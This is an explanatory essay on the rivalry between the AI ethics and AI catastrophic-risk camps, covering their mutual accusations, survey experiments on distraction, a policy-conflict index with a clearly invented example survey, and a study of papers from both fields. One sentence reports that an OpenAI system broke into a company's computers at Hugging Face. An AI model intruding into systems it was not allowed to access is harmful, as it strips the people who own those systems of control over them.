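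Torres argues that AI safety advocates and the people racing to build superintelligence came out of the same futurist movements, which Torres calls TESCREAL, an acronym for seven movements from transhumanism to longtermism. On this view, safety advocates who now call for a slowdown will rejoin the race once they believe they can control superintelligence. Häggström once thought it absurd to group the two together. He still rejects the grouping, but concedes that it has some support, because the heads of the leading labs endorse safety while racing ahead.

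The framework sorts people by their current beliefs and collaborators, so common ancestry does not settle whether the camps are rivals or two wings of one coalition. Torres's prediction is more useful. Many safety advocates want restraint because nobody yet knows how to control very capable AI, and a convincing solution would remove that reason. It would not satisfy an ethics researcher who objects to a few companies holding so much power, and it might worry her more, because those companies would then have powerful systems that reliably did what they wanted. The two camps could support the same restrictions for years and still disagree about when to lift them.

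The two camps do share an opponent in the accelerationists. The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* reports that Andreessen's firm backed a $100 million political fund to oppose strict AI safeguards, and that the fund ran advertisements in Texas and New York, two states with such safeguards in law. But the accelerationists' opponents also include populists and child-safety groups that belong to neither AI camp, so people with very different policy cores can oppose accelerationism.

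*More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, claiming that the differences between the camps "don't seem to matter" for policy recommendations. Even if this is true, the Swiss organisations show that people can agree on policies without sharing priorities. Häggström's proposal urges the camps to unite, which also suggests that they are not yet one coalition.

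### Was there ever one field?

In a 2023 blog post, the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called talk of a "schism" between the camps ahistorical because, she argued, AI ethics and AI safety were never a single whole. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, either existing or near at hand. If she is right, a person who studies hiring software and a person who fears superintelligence may have little in common beyond the term.

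The historical evidence mostly supports her. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the two fields to earlier work in technology ethics, science and technology studies, and safety engineering, and dates both from the mid-2010s. Having some shared origins does not mean they were once one field. Roytburg and Miller use the word "schism", but they also describe the communities as having developed in relative isolation. The papers they analyzed start in 2020, too late to show whether the two were ever united.

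Other writers see more unity today. *Measuring the Machine* places both camps within a single "Responsible AI community", and Bristow and colleagues call them overlapping communities. Bender's point about the past can still be true, because fields that began separately can later converge.

Bender's objection is a good reason to avoid the word "schism", but a weak reason to think that the camps are not rivals now. Farmers and conservationists can be rivals over a river without ever having belonged to the same movement. The framework requires only that rivals try to influence the same policy, and both AI camps did so in Brussels.

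### What this means for learning

The camps look most like two groups with different policy cores in a field whose coalitions are still forming. They are closest to being rivals when they compete to decide what a law is for, as they did over the AI Act, and closest to being allies when accelerationists endanger restrictions that both camps want. *Studying People to Study AI* summarises work by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who found that some researchers attack the other field, while others ignore it, coexist with it or try to build bridges to it.

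The hypothesis applies where the camps are rivals. Where they are wings of one coalition, a fierce fight with accelerationists could help them learn from each other, since Sabatier expected people to keep learning from their own side during intense conflicts. Ingold and colleagues cite research in which like-minded organisations stuck together more in adversarial fields, which suggests that a threatening opponent brings allies closer. Where the camps are separate fields, they may learn little because neither has much reason to read the other's work. In that case, calming the quarrel would not help, but having a problem that both had to solve might.

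A common opponent could also reduce the conflict without any learning. Suppose an industry group campaigns to repeal the audit law that the ethics researcher and the extinction-risk researcher both support. The two researchers stop criticising each other in public, and a survey finds that hostility between the camps has fallen from high to moderate. The hypothesis would now predict more learning, but the researchers may be spending their time answering the industry group, and each may be as unwilling as ever to accept a point from the other.

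The toy model of the upside-down U calculates learning by multiplying attention by openness. When conflict was at 0.9, attention was 0.9 and openness was 0.1, so learning was 0.09. If the common opponent lowers attention to 0.5 but leaves openness at 0.1, learning falls to 0.05, even though the conflict looks milder.

None of these studies tests this possibility, but some of their findings make it plausible. Ingold and colleagues list shared opponents as one reason organisations in new fields can coordinate before their beliefs are settled. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement between Democrats and Republicans was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have accepted light rules because they cost little or implied approval of the technology, while Democrats may have seen the same rules as a step towards stronger ones.

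The Public Welfare Foundation (2025) describes "coalitions of convenience", which form against a particular threat and usually disband once they have dealt with it, but occasionally develop into stable coalitions. To find out whether an alliance between the AI camps is temporary or becoming stable, researchers would have to measure beliefs separately from hostility, and measure both again after the threat had passed.

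## What do the camps accuse each other of, and are the accusations true?

The AI ethics camp says the catastrophic-risk camp distracts people from present harms, spreads hype that helps AI companies, helps those companies shape their own regulation, and has its roots in a suspect ideology. The catastrophic-risk camp says its critics deny what AI can do, neglect the scale of the danger, and shut out people who raise it.

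Any of these accusations can target a position or a motive. An ethics researcher might say that rules to prevent extinction would favour the largest companies, which economists could check. If she says her opponents want the rules for that reason, she is making a claim about their intentions, and they are unlikely to learn anything from it. Inaccurate attacks on motive are the usual sign of a devil shift, in which opponents see each other as more malicious and powerful than they are.

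### What the ethics camp objects to

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, presents a careful version of the distraction claim. They accept that extinction is possible, though very unlikely. But they argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so attention gathers on a few risks. Making extinction a global priority would therefore, they argue, take resources away from problems such as surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They add that rules written with superintelligence in mind may be a poor fit for present problems. For example, limits on the open release of models might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but they could also make AI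 less transparent and protect monopolies.

An editorial in *Nature* that year more bluntly likened the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand". It said that the spectre of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating them (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*).

The charge of hype has continued since the 2023 debate. Ball wrote *We're all going to die, but not from AI* in October 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Ball thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of super-smart men who build things the rest of us cannot understand. On this view, warnings of danger only add to the builders' reputation for genius. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a scholarly version of the argument,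 describes how companies and investors present building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks, as a moral duty. It objects that this leaves out inequality and the energy and water that AI already consumes.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, explains why extinction might be a convenient risk for a company to worry about. The company keeps its profits unless AI escapes control and causes extinction, in which case nobody would be left to care about losing them. Safety research also lets the company look responsible while it avoids answering for the harm it does now.

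Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. *Measuring the Machine* quotes Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher, calling the 2023 extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". Bristow and colleagues list several ways talk of extinction could help AI companies capture regulation. Executives could dominate the discussion of rules by implying that only they understand the danger, and they could encourage requirements that only large companies can afford. They could also appear to welcome regulation that would not affect their ordinary products.

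The accusation about ideology comes mainly from Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile Torres. Gebru criticised effective altruism's version of AI safety in a 2022 essay for *Wired*. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces a paper she later wrote with Torres. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that the acronym began as shorthand, because the same people kept turning up in several of these movements and spelling out the connections each time was unmanageable. *Whose Safety?* (2026) retells the argument that the seven movements continue the eugenics tradition and pair the promise of a utopia with the threat of an apocalypse. According to the argument, fear of the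 apocalypse has driven their members to try to build AGI first instead of stopping them from building it.

### What the catastrophic-risk camp objects to

According to Bristow and colleagues, safety researchers complain that their critics dismiss recent progress, for instance by calling language models "spicy autocorrect", without asking whether such models could become the basis of autonomous agents. The safety researchers also worry that working only on today's harms is like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic.

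Price, a philosopher, makes the accusation about scale. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose failure killed seven people. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. Anyone who wants to set extinction aside would have to be extremely sure that the risk is low enough, and he doubts that the editors of *Nature* had the expertise to be that sure.

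Safety researchers complain of gatekeeping. They say they have been punished socially and professionally for raising concerns in good faith, and insulted when they expected arguments. The insults are easy to verify. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compares safety researchers to drone bloggers whom society pays vast sums to worry about superintelligent dogs growing thumbs. Their claims of punishment are much harder to verify. Ethics researchers similarly say that the safety camp has dismissed their work as "pet issues" and that companies have penalized some of them for raising harms. Bristow and colleagues report both camps' complaints but give no figures for how often researchers on either side are punished.

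### Positions and motives

Each accusation has a version about positions and a version about motives:

| Accusation | Tier of belief at stake | Aimed at a position | Aimed at a motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Secondary (the effect), policy core (the priority) | Attention to extinction leaves less for present harms. | They talk about extinction to change the subject. |
| Hype | Policy core | AI is far less capable than they think. | They exaggerate in order to sell it. |
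| Regulatory capture | Secondary | Rules about extinction would favour the largest companies. | They want rules that shut out competitors. |
| Ideological roots | Deep core | Their moral theory undervalues people alive today. | They are carrying on the work of eugenicists. |
| Denial of capabilities | Policy core | They underestimate what AI can do. | They refuse to look, because their rivals would turn out to be right. |
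| Neglect of scale | Deep core | Even a small chance of killing everyone should matter a great deal. | They care only about their own causes. |
| Gatekeeping | None (it concerns conduct) | They insult people when they should answer them. | They are protecting their own standing. |

Writers often move from criticizing the other camp's positions, or their effects, to accusing it of bad motives. *Nature*'s editors went from saying that talk of extinction attracts investment to suggesting that it is meant to deceive, like a conjuror's trick. Richards and colleagues write almost entirely about positions. Price recognizes that he could attack the editors' motives, but he chooses what he calls the most charitable explanation, that they had missed the principle.

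Under the moderate-conflict hypothesis, the camps are most likely to learn from each other about the effects of distraction and capture, because these are factual questions and at least one side can concede a point on them without giving up a core belief. Researchers have tested the effects of distraction.

### Does talk of extinction make people care less about present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, balancing each sample for ideology and gender. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

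One group in each study read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Only the third study asked for all three ratings.

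The extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction. Ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
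| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted values account for the many hypotheses tested in the studies. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the first is significant.

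The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. This result narrowly misses statistical significance, but it is the best evidence for distraction in these data. The larger third study did not replicate it. That study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a plausible range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely. Half of the second study's participants were British, so nationality may explain why the results differ.

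Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They argue that people become more concerned about AI when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and that talk of extinction has not produced sustained mobilisation. If they are right, people who campaign on extinction risk have a practical reason to talk about the ethics camp's subjects.

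These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people who start worrying about extinction stop worrying about bias. They are weak evidence about institutions, because a participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a legislative committee with one free afternoon can hold only one hearing. Reading five headlines is also not equivalent to years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that the discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

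### Do institutions have to choose?

In late 2023, after extinction risk had been prominent in the news for several months, an AI governance researcher who leaned towards the catastrophic-risk camp looked for five signs that the topic was drawing attention away from present harms.

The first was policy. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and transparency. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness.

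The evidence from Google searches was mixed. In a simple statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright, but a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. On Twitter, prominent ethics advocates gained followers at least as fast as before.

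Grants to AI ethics groups also did not fall. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. DAIR received $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier $1 million over three. Ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

The last indicator was a comparison with environmentalism, where people rarely complain that climate change distracts from overfishing. The comparison was of little use, because hardly anyone who cares about current environmental damage dismisses the more speculative kind, and the few who dismiss it do complain that it is a distraction.

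None of this shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction. AI as a whole attracted far more attention in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, so ethics groups could have gained money and followers and still gained less than they would have otherwise. Foundations can also take many months to change their priorities, so grants made that August may reflect decisions from before the headlines.

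Suppose a committee holds six hearings on AI in a year, two of them about losing control of it. Without that topic, the committee might have held two more hearings on present harms, or it might have held only four hearings on AI. Counting hearings, grants or articles alone can't show which would have happened. A better test would follow the same committees, funders and newspapers over several years and look at what they dropped. Newspapers are especially hard to predict. A technology reporter who spends the week on extinction is not writing about hiring software, but editors can assign more reporters to a subject that has become important, as they did with Ukraine in 2022.

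Loi and colleagues point to a large imbalance in funding. Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has by their account directed $336 million to AI safety research, far more than the grants to ethics groups above. But that money was diverted from present harms only if it would otherwise have gone to work on them, and much of it might have gone to global health instead. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. If so, ethics groups probably had little chance of getting it.

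Some policymakers do believe they have to choose between addressing existential risk and addressing present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a report from Britain's House of Lords which called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. According to Brookings, a think tank in Washington, policymakers turned away from existential risk at the 2025 summit in Paris, a change Brookings welcomed because resources were limited. We can test whether concern about extinction had been crowding out present harms by checking whether officials did more about those harms after that change.

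### Are the warnings a way to sell AI?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who shares the catastrophic-risk camp's worries, replies to the charges of distraction, hype and capture together. He argues that companies cannot have invented the warnings, because people with nothing to gain also give them. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI will kill everyone, left OpenAI that year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

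Alexander also argues that the heads of AI companies were worried about AI before they had companies. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating how to deal with the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he spoke publicly about his fear that competition would lead companies to neglect safety. Finally, Alexander argues that such a plot would be very stupid.

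This is strong evidence against the claim that companies made up the danger to sell their products. It is much weaker evidence against Ball's suspicion that the industry's leaders have come to believe their own myth. People can be sincere and still profit from what they say. Bristow and colleagues report that some ethics researchers want the other camp to admit only that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. A safety researcher could accept this claim about effects without admitting to any bad motive.

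It is less clear that the benefit is large. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into three steps: hype and investment grew, talk of extinction caused the growth, and the growth reduced action on present harms. The paper finds the second step doubtful. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry. People in the industry also disagree about the risk. Yann LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, and the investor Marc Andreessen has called slowing AI down a form of murder. If predicting extinction were simply good marketing, we would expect them to do it too.

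The argument that worrying about extinction costs companies nothing is also incomplete. Loi and colleagues are right that extinction does not appear on a balance sheet, but measures to prevent it can. A company could lose a great deal of money if it had to pause training for six months, or to coordinate with its rivals to slow progress, as some company leaders now propose.

The evidence on regulatory capture is harder to interpret. Andreessen's firm has backed a $100 million fund that opposes strict safeguards. That could mean safeguards are bad for the industry, but critics who allege capture would also expect this opposition, since smaller companies and their investors would be the ones shut out. OpenAI's support for independent audits is also consistent with capture, but OpenAI may just think audits are a good idea. To establish capture, someone would have to show that a large company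 shaped a particular rule, that the rule hurts competitors more than the company itself, and that a different rule would have protected the public at least as well.

Loi and colleagues cite a fellowship from Open Philanthropy as evidence of a different kind of influence. It placed an adviser named Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's year-long work on AI policy. The case shows that effective altruists had access to lawmakers, but showing capture by industry would also require evidence that they share the companies' interests.

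That link has grown stronger. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded one of the movement's best-known funders and is married to Anthropic's president, joined the company in January 2025. According to one estimate discussed among effective altruists, the movement's supporters may hold Anthropic shares worth $5 billion to $30 billion, or more. Some effective altruists worry that organisations hoping for a share of this wealth will go easy on Anthropic and be too hard on OpenAI. Others expect donations to go to groups whose research suits Anthropic rather than to groups asking it to stop, which could happen without any donor intending it.

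Some people who fear catastrophe now publish the same criticism. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have become too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let machines inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead. The article appeared in *AI Frontiers*, which has also published a warning from Dan Hendrycks that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful machines. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement. Critics in the ethics camp had been saying something similar for years, though this does not show that anyone learned it from them.

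### Do the ideological roots matter?

Part of the TESCREAL argument is true. The movements overlap, and some of the same people helped to found, fund or staff them. Alexander cites Amodei's worries in 2013 as evidence that the warnings are sincere, but Gebru and Torres could cite the same facts as evidence that the people who feared superintelligence went on to build the companies racing towards it.

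The argument is weaker as a claim about shared beliefs than as one about shared acquaintances. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan describes a loosely connected group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley and asks whether the label is informative. A person can donate to effective altruist charities without wanting to live forever, or fear extinction without having heard of cosmism. Bristow and colleagues point out that even the critics who coined the term admit they are unsure how many AI developers hold the beliefs it covers.

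The origins of a belief also don't settle whether it is true. If a eugenicist were the first to warn that a bridge was about to fall, engineers would still have to inspect it. Origins matter more when people are deciding what kind of future to aim for. Someone who thinks humanity's purpose is to create trillions of digital minds may want to make superintelligence safe and then build it as soon as possible, and people who don't share that aim have good reason to ask about it. Bristow and colleagues therefore recommend separating the general idea of AI safety from particular versions of it.

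The accusation about ideology is the least likely to lead to learning, because it targets deep core beliefs and often motives as well. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult" and recalls a colleague at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk saying that it "is the devil". Few effective altruists are likely to read past that to the passages about conflicts of interest. Such attacks also come from outside the ethics camp. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting "doom".

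### Do the critics deny capabilities or neglect scale?

The charge of denial fits some critics much better than others. "Spicy autocorrect" badly misdescribes systems that can break into a company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. But Loi and colleagues write that highly capable models already need urgent governance, and that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously. Richards and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that superintelligence would arrive, but still thought extinction unlikely. They argued that AI would depend on people for its power and chips until the whole supply chain was automated, and that people would have many chances to intervene before then.

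The accusation of neglecting scale is also a poor fit for critics who have multiplied the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill, but disagree about the probability. By that measure of importance, a 1 in 100 chance of killing 8 billion people equals 80 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 10 million chance equals 800. Richards and colleagues believe the probability is low enough for other problems to come first.

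Loi and colleagues object to multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the number of lives at stake. Once a longtermist counts a practically infinite number of future people, even a minuscule probability outweighs every present concern, including human rights. They do not think anyone should trade human rights for expected lives. This is a serious objection to longtermism, but it does not apply to someone who counts only people alive today and believes the risk is 1 in 100.

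They also distrust the probabilities, since surveys of AI researchers collect personal judgements about something that has never happened. Price answers that the Challenger's engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that doing nothing is also a choice. Both points can be right. The estimates may be little better than guesses, but over half of the researchers in the survey Alexander cites gave a probability of 10% or more. For the risk to be as low as Price's limit of 1 in 10 million, those researchers would have to be wrong by a factor of at least a million.

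Loi and colleagues also turn the accusation of neglect back on longtermists. They argue that human rights violations can erode democracy, and that a weakened democracy may be unable to cooperate against a threat to its existence. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI and say longtermists give it far less attention, perhaps because it is harder to model. This is probably the ethics camp's easiest argument for safety researchers to take up, since it appeals to something they already care about.

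### Is the argument really about status?

Steven Byrnes, who is very concerned about extinction, offered another explanation of the distraction claim in a September 2023 post that Bristow and colleagues cite, calling it "a thinly-disguised fight over group status". He argues that nobody says talking about police incompetence distracts from police corruption, even though newspapers have limited space for both, because the same people usually care about both and attention to one problem helps them with the other. Extinction and algorithmic bias, however, have different advocates. If governments act on extinction, they imply that people like Eliezer Yudkowsky were right and people like Gebru were wrong, and the public may then trust Yudkowsky's side more and Gebru's side less on everything else. Byrnes advises his own side never to call for work on extinction instead of work on present harms.

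Byrnes's account explains why the claim provokes such strong feelings, and why it persists when surveys find no distraction. But it is also an accusation about motives, and it is hard to test because he doesn't think anyone consciously reasons this way. He believes that the literal argument about limited attention and money makes no sense, and that people don't really mean it. Richards and colleagues, however, do mean it, and they never mention anyone's standing. They compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which governments spend little on because they consider it improbable.

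A reader of the post replied that Byrnes had chosen the wrong comparison. For someone who thinks the fear of uncontrollable AI is absurd, the right comparison is between police corruption and police officers possessed by demons. If journalists kept asking a police reformer about demons, she would call the subject a distraction, whatever she thought of the people who believed in them. The distraction claim would then follow from the factual belief that nobody will lose control of AI. That is a policy core belief, and a survey of newspaper readers is unlikely to change it.

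## How intense is the conflict by the measures we have?

The insults and accusations show that some people in each camp are very angry, but not how common that anger is or whether the quarrel is worse than other policy disputes. Both questions matter for the moderate-conflict hypothesis.

Political scientists have a method for measuring the intensity of a conflict, but nobody appears to have applied it to the AI camps. The best available figures come from two large studies of research papers, which measure how often the camps discuss each other's work and write together, not how hostile they are.

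### How policy scholars score a conflict

*Policy Conflict Framework* (Weible and Heikkila, 2017) separates what people in a dispute think from what they do. A conflict is more intense when people's positions are further apart, when they find their opponents' positions more threatening, and when they are less willing to compromise. The threat need not be personal, since the definition that Bailey (2021) quotes includes harm "to themselves or society". People in a conflict may lobby, build networks and compete to define what the issue is about. Conflict can also differ between levels, so two people may fight over one bill and not interact elsewhere in the field.

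Weible and Heikkila tried the method on the dispute over fracking in Colorado. In 2015 they invited 453 people to take a survey, and 213 (47%) replied. They chose whom to invite from news reports, public hearings and interviewees' recommendations.

To measure divergence, they asked whether Colorado should stop fracking, limit it, continue at the current rate, expand it moderately or expand it extensively. They numbered these answers from 1 to 5. The average was 2.96, and a person's divergence was the distance between their answer and that average. Someone who wanted to stop fracking scored 1.96, and someone content with the current rate scored 0.04.

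Respondents rated how much the views and actions of people on the other side threatened them personally or professionally, and how much those views and actions threatened Colorado. Each rating was on a five-point scale, and the two add up to a threat score between 2 and 10.

The study measured unwillingness to compromise by asking people what they would accept if circumstances changed. Supporters of fracking said whether they would accept strict limits if, for example, convincing evidence showed that it seriously threatened public health. Opponents said whether they would accept a large expansion if, for example, scientists showed it was completely safe. The more firmly people refused, the higher their score, up to 5.

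Weible and Heikkila then gave each person 1, 2 or 3 points on each dimension, for low, medium or high. A score counts as high if it is at least one standard deviation above the average, and as low if it is at least one below. (The standard deviation measures how widely the answers are spread.) The last two columns here follow from the published averages:

| Dimension | Average | Standard deviation | Low | High |
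|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average position | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.21 or less | 1.71 or more |
| Perceived threat (2 to 10) | 6.83 | 2.25 | 4.58 or less | 9.08 or more |
| Unwillingness to compromise (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 0.81 | 2.48 or less | 4.10 or more |

People count as highly divergent only if they wanted to stop fracking or expand it extensively, and as highly threatened only if they gave the strongest possible answer to both threat questions.

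Multiplying the three scores gives an index from 1 to 27. Someone who scores 2, the middle value, on every dimension gets 8. The Colorado average was 9.48, with a standard deviation of 7.17, so respondents perceived very different amounts of conflict, even in a dispute with a reputation for bitterness.

A second index counts how many of eight political activities a person had taken part in over the previous two years. The average was 5.89. Some of these activities are friendly. While 90% of respondents had countered their opponents' arguments, 77% had collaborated with opponents and 63% had brokered agreements. A high score therefore means that a person was active, but not necessarily hostile.

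The final step divides each index by its maximum and multiplies the two results. The average was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is less low than it looks, because someone in the middle on all three attitudes who had done all eight activities would score only 8/27 × 8/8 = 0.30.

### An invented survey of the two camps

Suppose a researcher asks 200 people, half from each camp, how much of their time auditors should spend testing whether AI could escape human control. They answer on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all of it). Every number in this example is invented.

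The average position is 3. People are on average 1.0 away from it, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so a distance of 1.7 or more counts as high. Threat averages 6.5 with a standard deviation of 2.2, so 8.7 or more is high and 4.3 or less is low. Unwillingness to compromise averages 3.3 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so 4.1 or more is high and 2.5 or less is low. Four of the respondents are the two researchers who testified about the audit bill, a campaigner from the ethics camp and a lobbyist from the catastrophic-risk camp:

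| Invented respondent | Position | Distance | Threat | Unwillingness | Points | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics campaigner | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4.2 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| Ethics researcher | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.4 | 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 |
| Extinction-risk researcher | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 |
| Catastrophic-risk lobbyist | 5 | 2 | 8 | 4.5 | 3 × 2 × 3 | 18 |

The two people from the ethics camp average 15.5, close to the average of 13 for the two from the catastrophic-risk camp. But the ethics camp's campaigner and researcher are 23 points apart, so their average describes neither of them. The researcher might well learn something from the other camp, while the campaigner probably would not.

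The result also depends heavily on which question the survey asks. If it had asked how strictly governments should regulate AI companies, nearly everyone in both camps might have answered 4 or 5, and the same 200 people would have looked like allies. A survey of the AI camps would need at least two questions about positions, one on how strict regulation should be and one on what it is for.

A more serious problem is that the index's cut-offs move with the average score. If the researcher repeated the survey a year later and everybody's threat score had risen by one point, nobody's index would change. The average would now be 7.5, and the cut-off for "high" would have risen from 8.7 to 9.7. The lobbyist's threat score would have gone from 8 to 9 but would still count as medium, so his index would stay at 18. Under the old cut-off, a 9 would have counted as high, and his index would have risen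 to 27.

For the same reason, the Colorado average of 9.48 does not show that the fracking dispute was moderate. The index scores each person relative to others in the same dispute. Most people are near the average on each dimension, so the average score tends to be near 8 or a little above it whether the dispute is mild or intense. The raw answers are more useful for comparing disputes. In Colorado, threat averaged 6.83 on a scale with a midpoint of 6, and unwillingness to compromise averaged 3.29 on a scale with a midpoint of 3. If the AI camps answered similar questions, we could at least learn whether they felt more or less threatened than people on either side of the fracking dispute.

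### How the camps treat each other in research papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did the largest study of how the two fields engage with each other. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection, 35 laboratories, and individual researchers.

GPT-6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. Integration is how far it combines the concerns of both in one framework. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high, which produces four groups. The study could not obtain the full text of 19 papers, so these figures cover 3,536:

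| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Disengaged papers make up 95.4% of the total. Many of them never mention the other field, which is absent from 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers. Most of the papers that do mention it do so only in passing.

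To check the model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had at first put in the three rarer groups. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is fairly weak. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. These higher figures partly reflect how persuasive the model's reasons were, so the earlier ones are a better guide to the scores' reliability.

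The other 100 papers in the check were a random sample of those the model had classed as disengaged, used to estimate how many engaged papers it could have missed. Even if the model had classified all 100 correctly, its error rate among the rest could plausibly be up to about 3%. That would mean about 100 more engaged papers, and disengagement would fall from 95.4% to about 92%. The main finding would still hold, but the counts for the rarer groups could easily be wrong by half.

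The group names also suggest more conflict than the scores behind them show. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields. But a paper about making image recognition more reliable, which has no reason to discuss them, gets the same scores as a paper whose author is avoiding the subject. A safety paper about fairness also counts as disengaged if it never discusses ethics as a field. "Radical confrontation" suggests an attempt to discredit the other side, but a paper can be put in that group if it discusses the other field's views at length, disagrees politely and combines nothing. One example criticizes a position in a way the other camp could learn from, arguing that people who worry about losing control of AI assume abilities that systems in use often lack.

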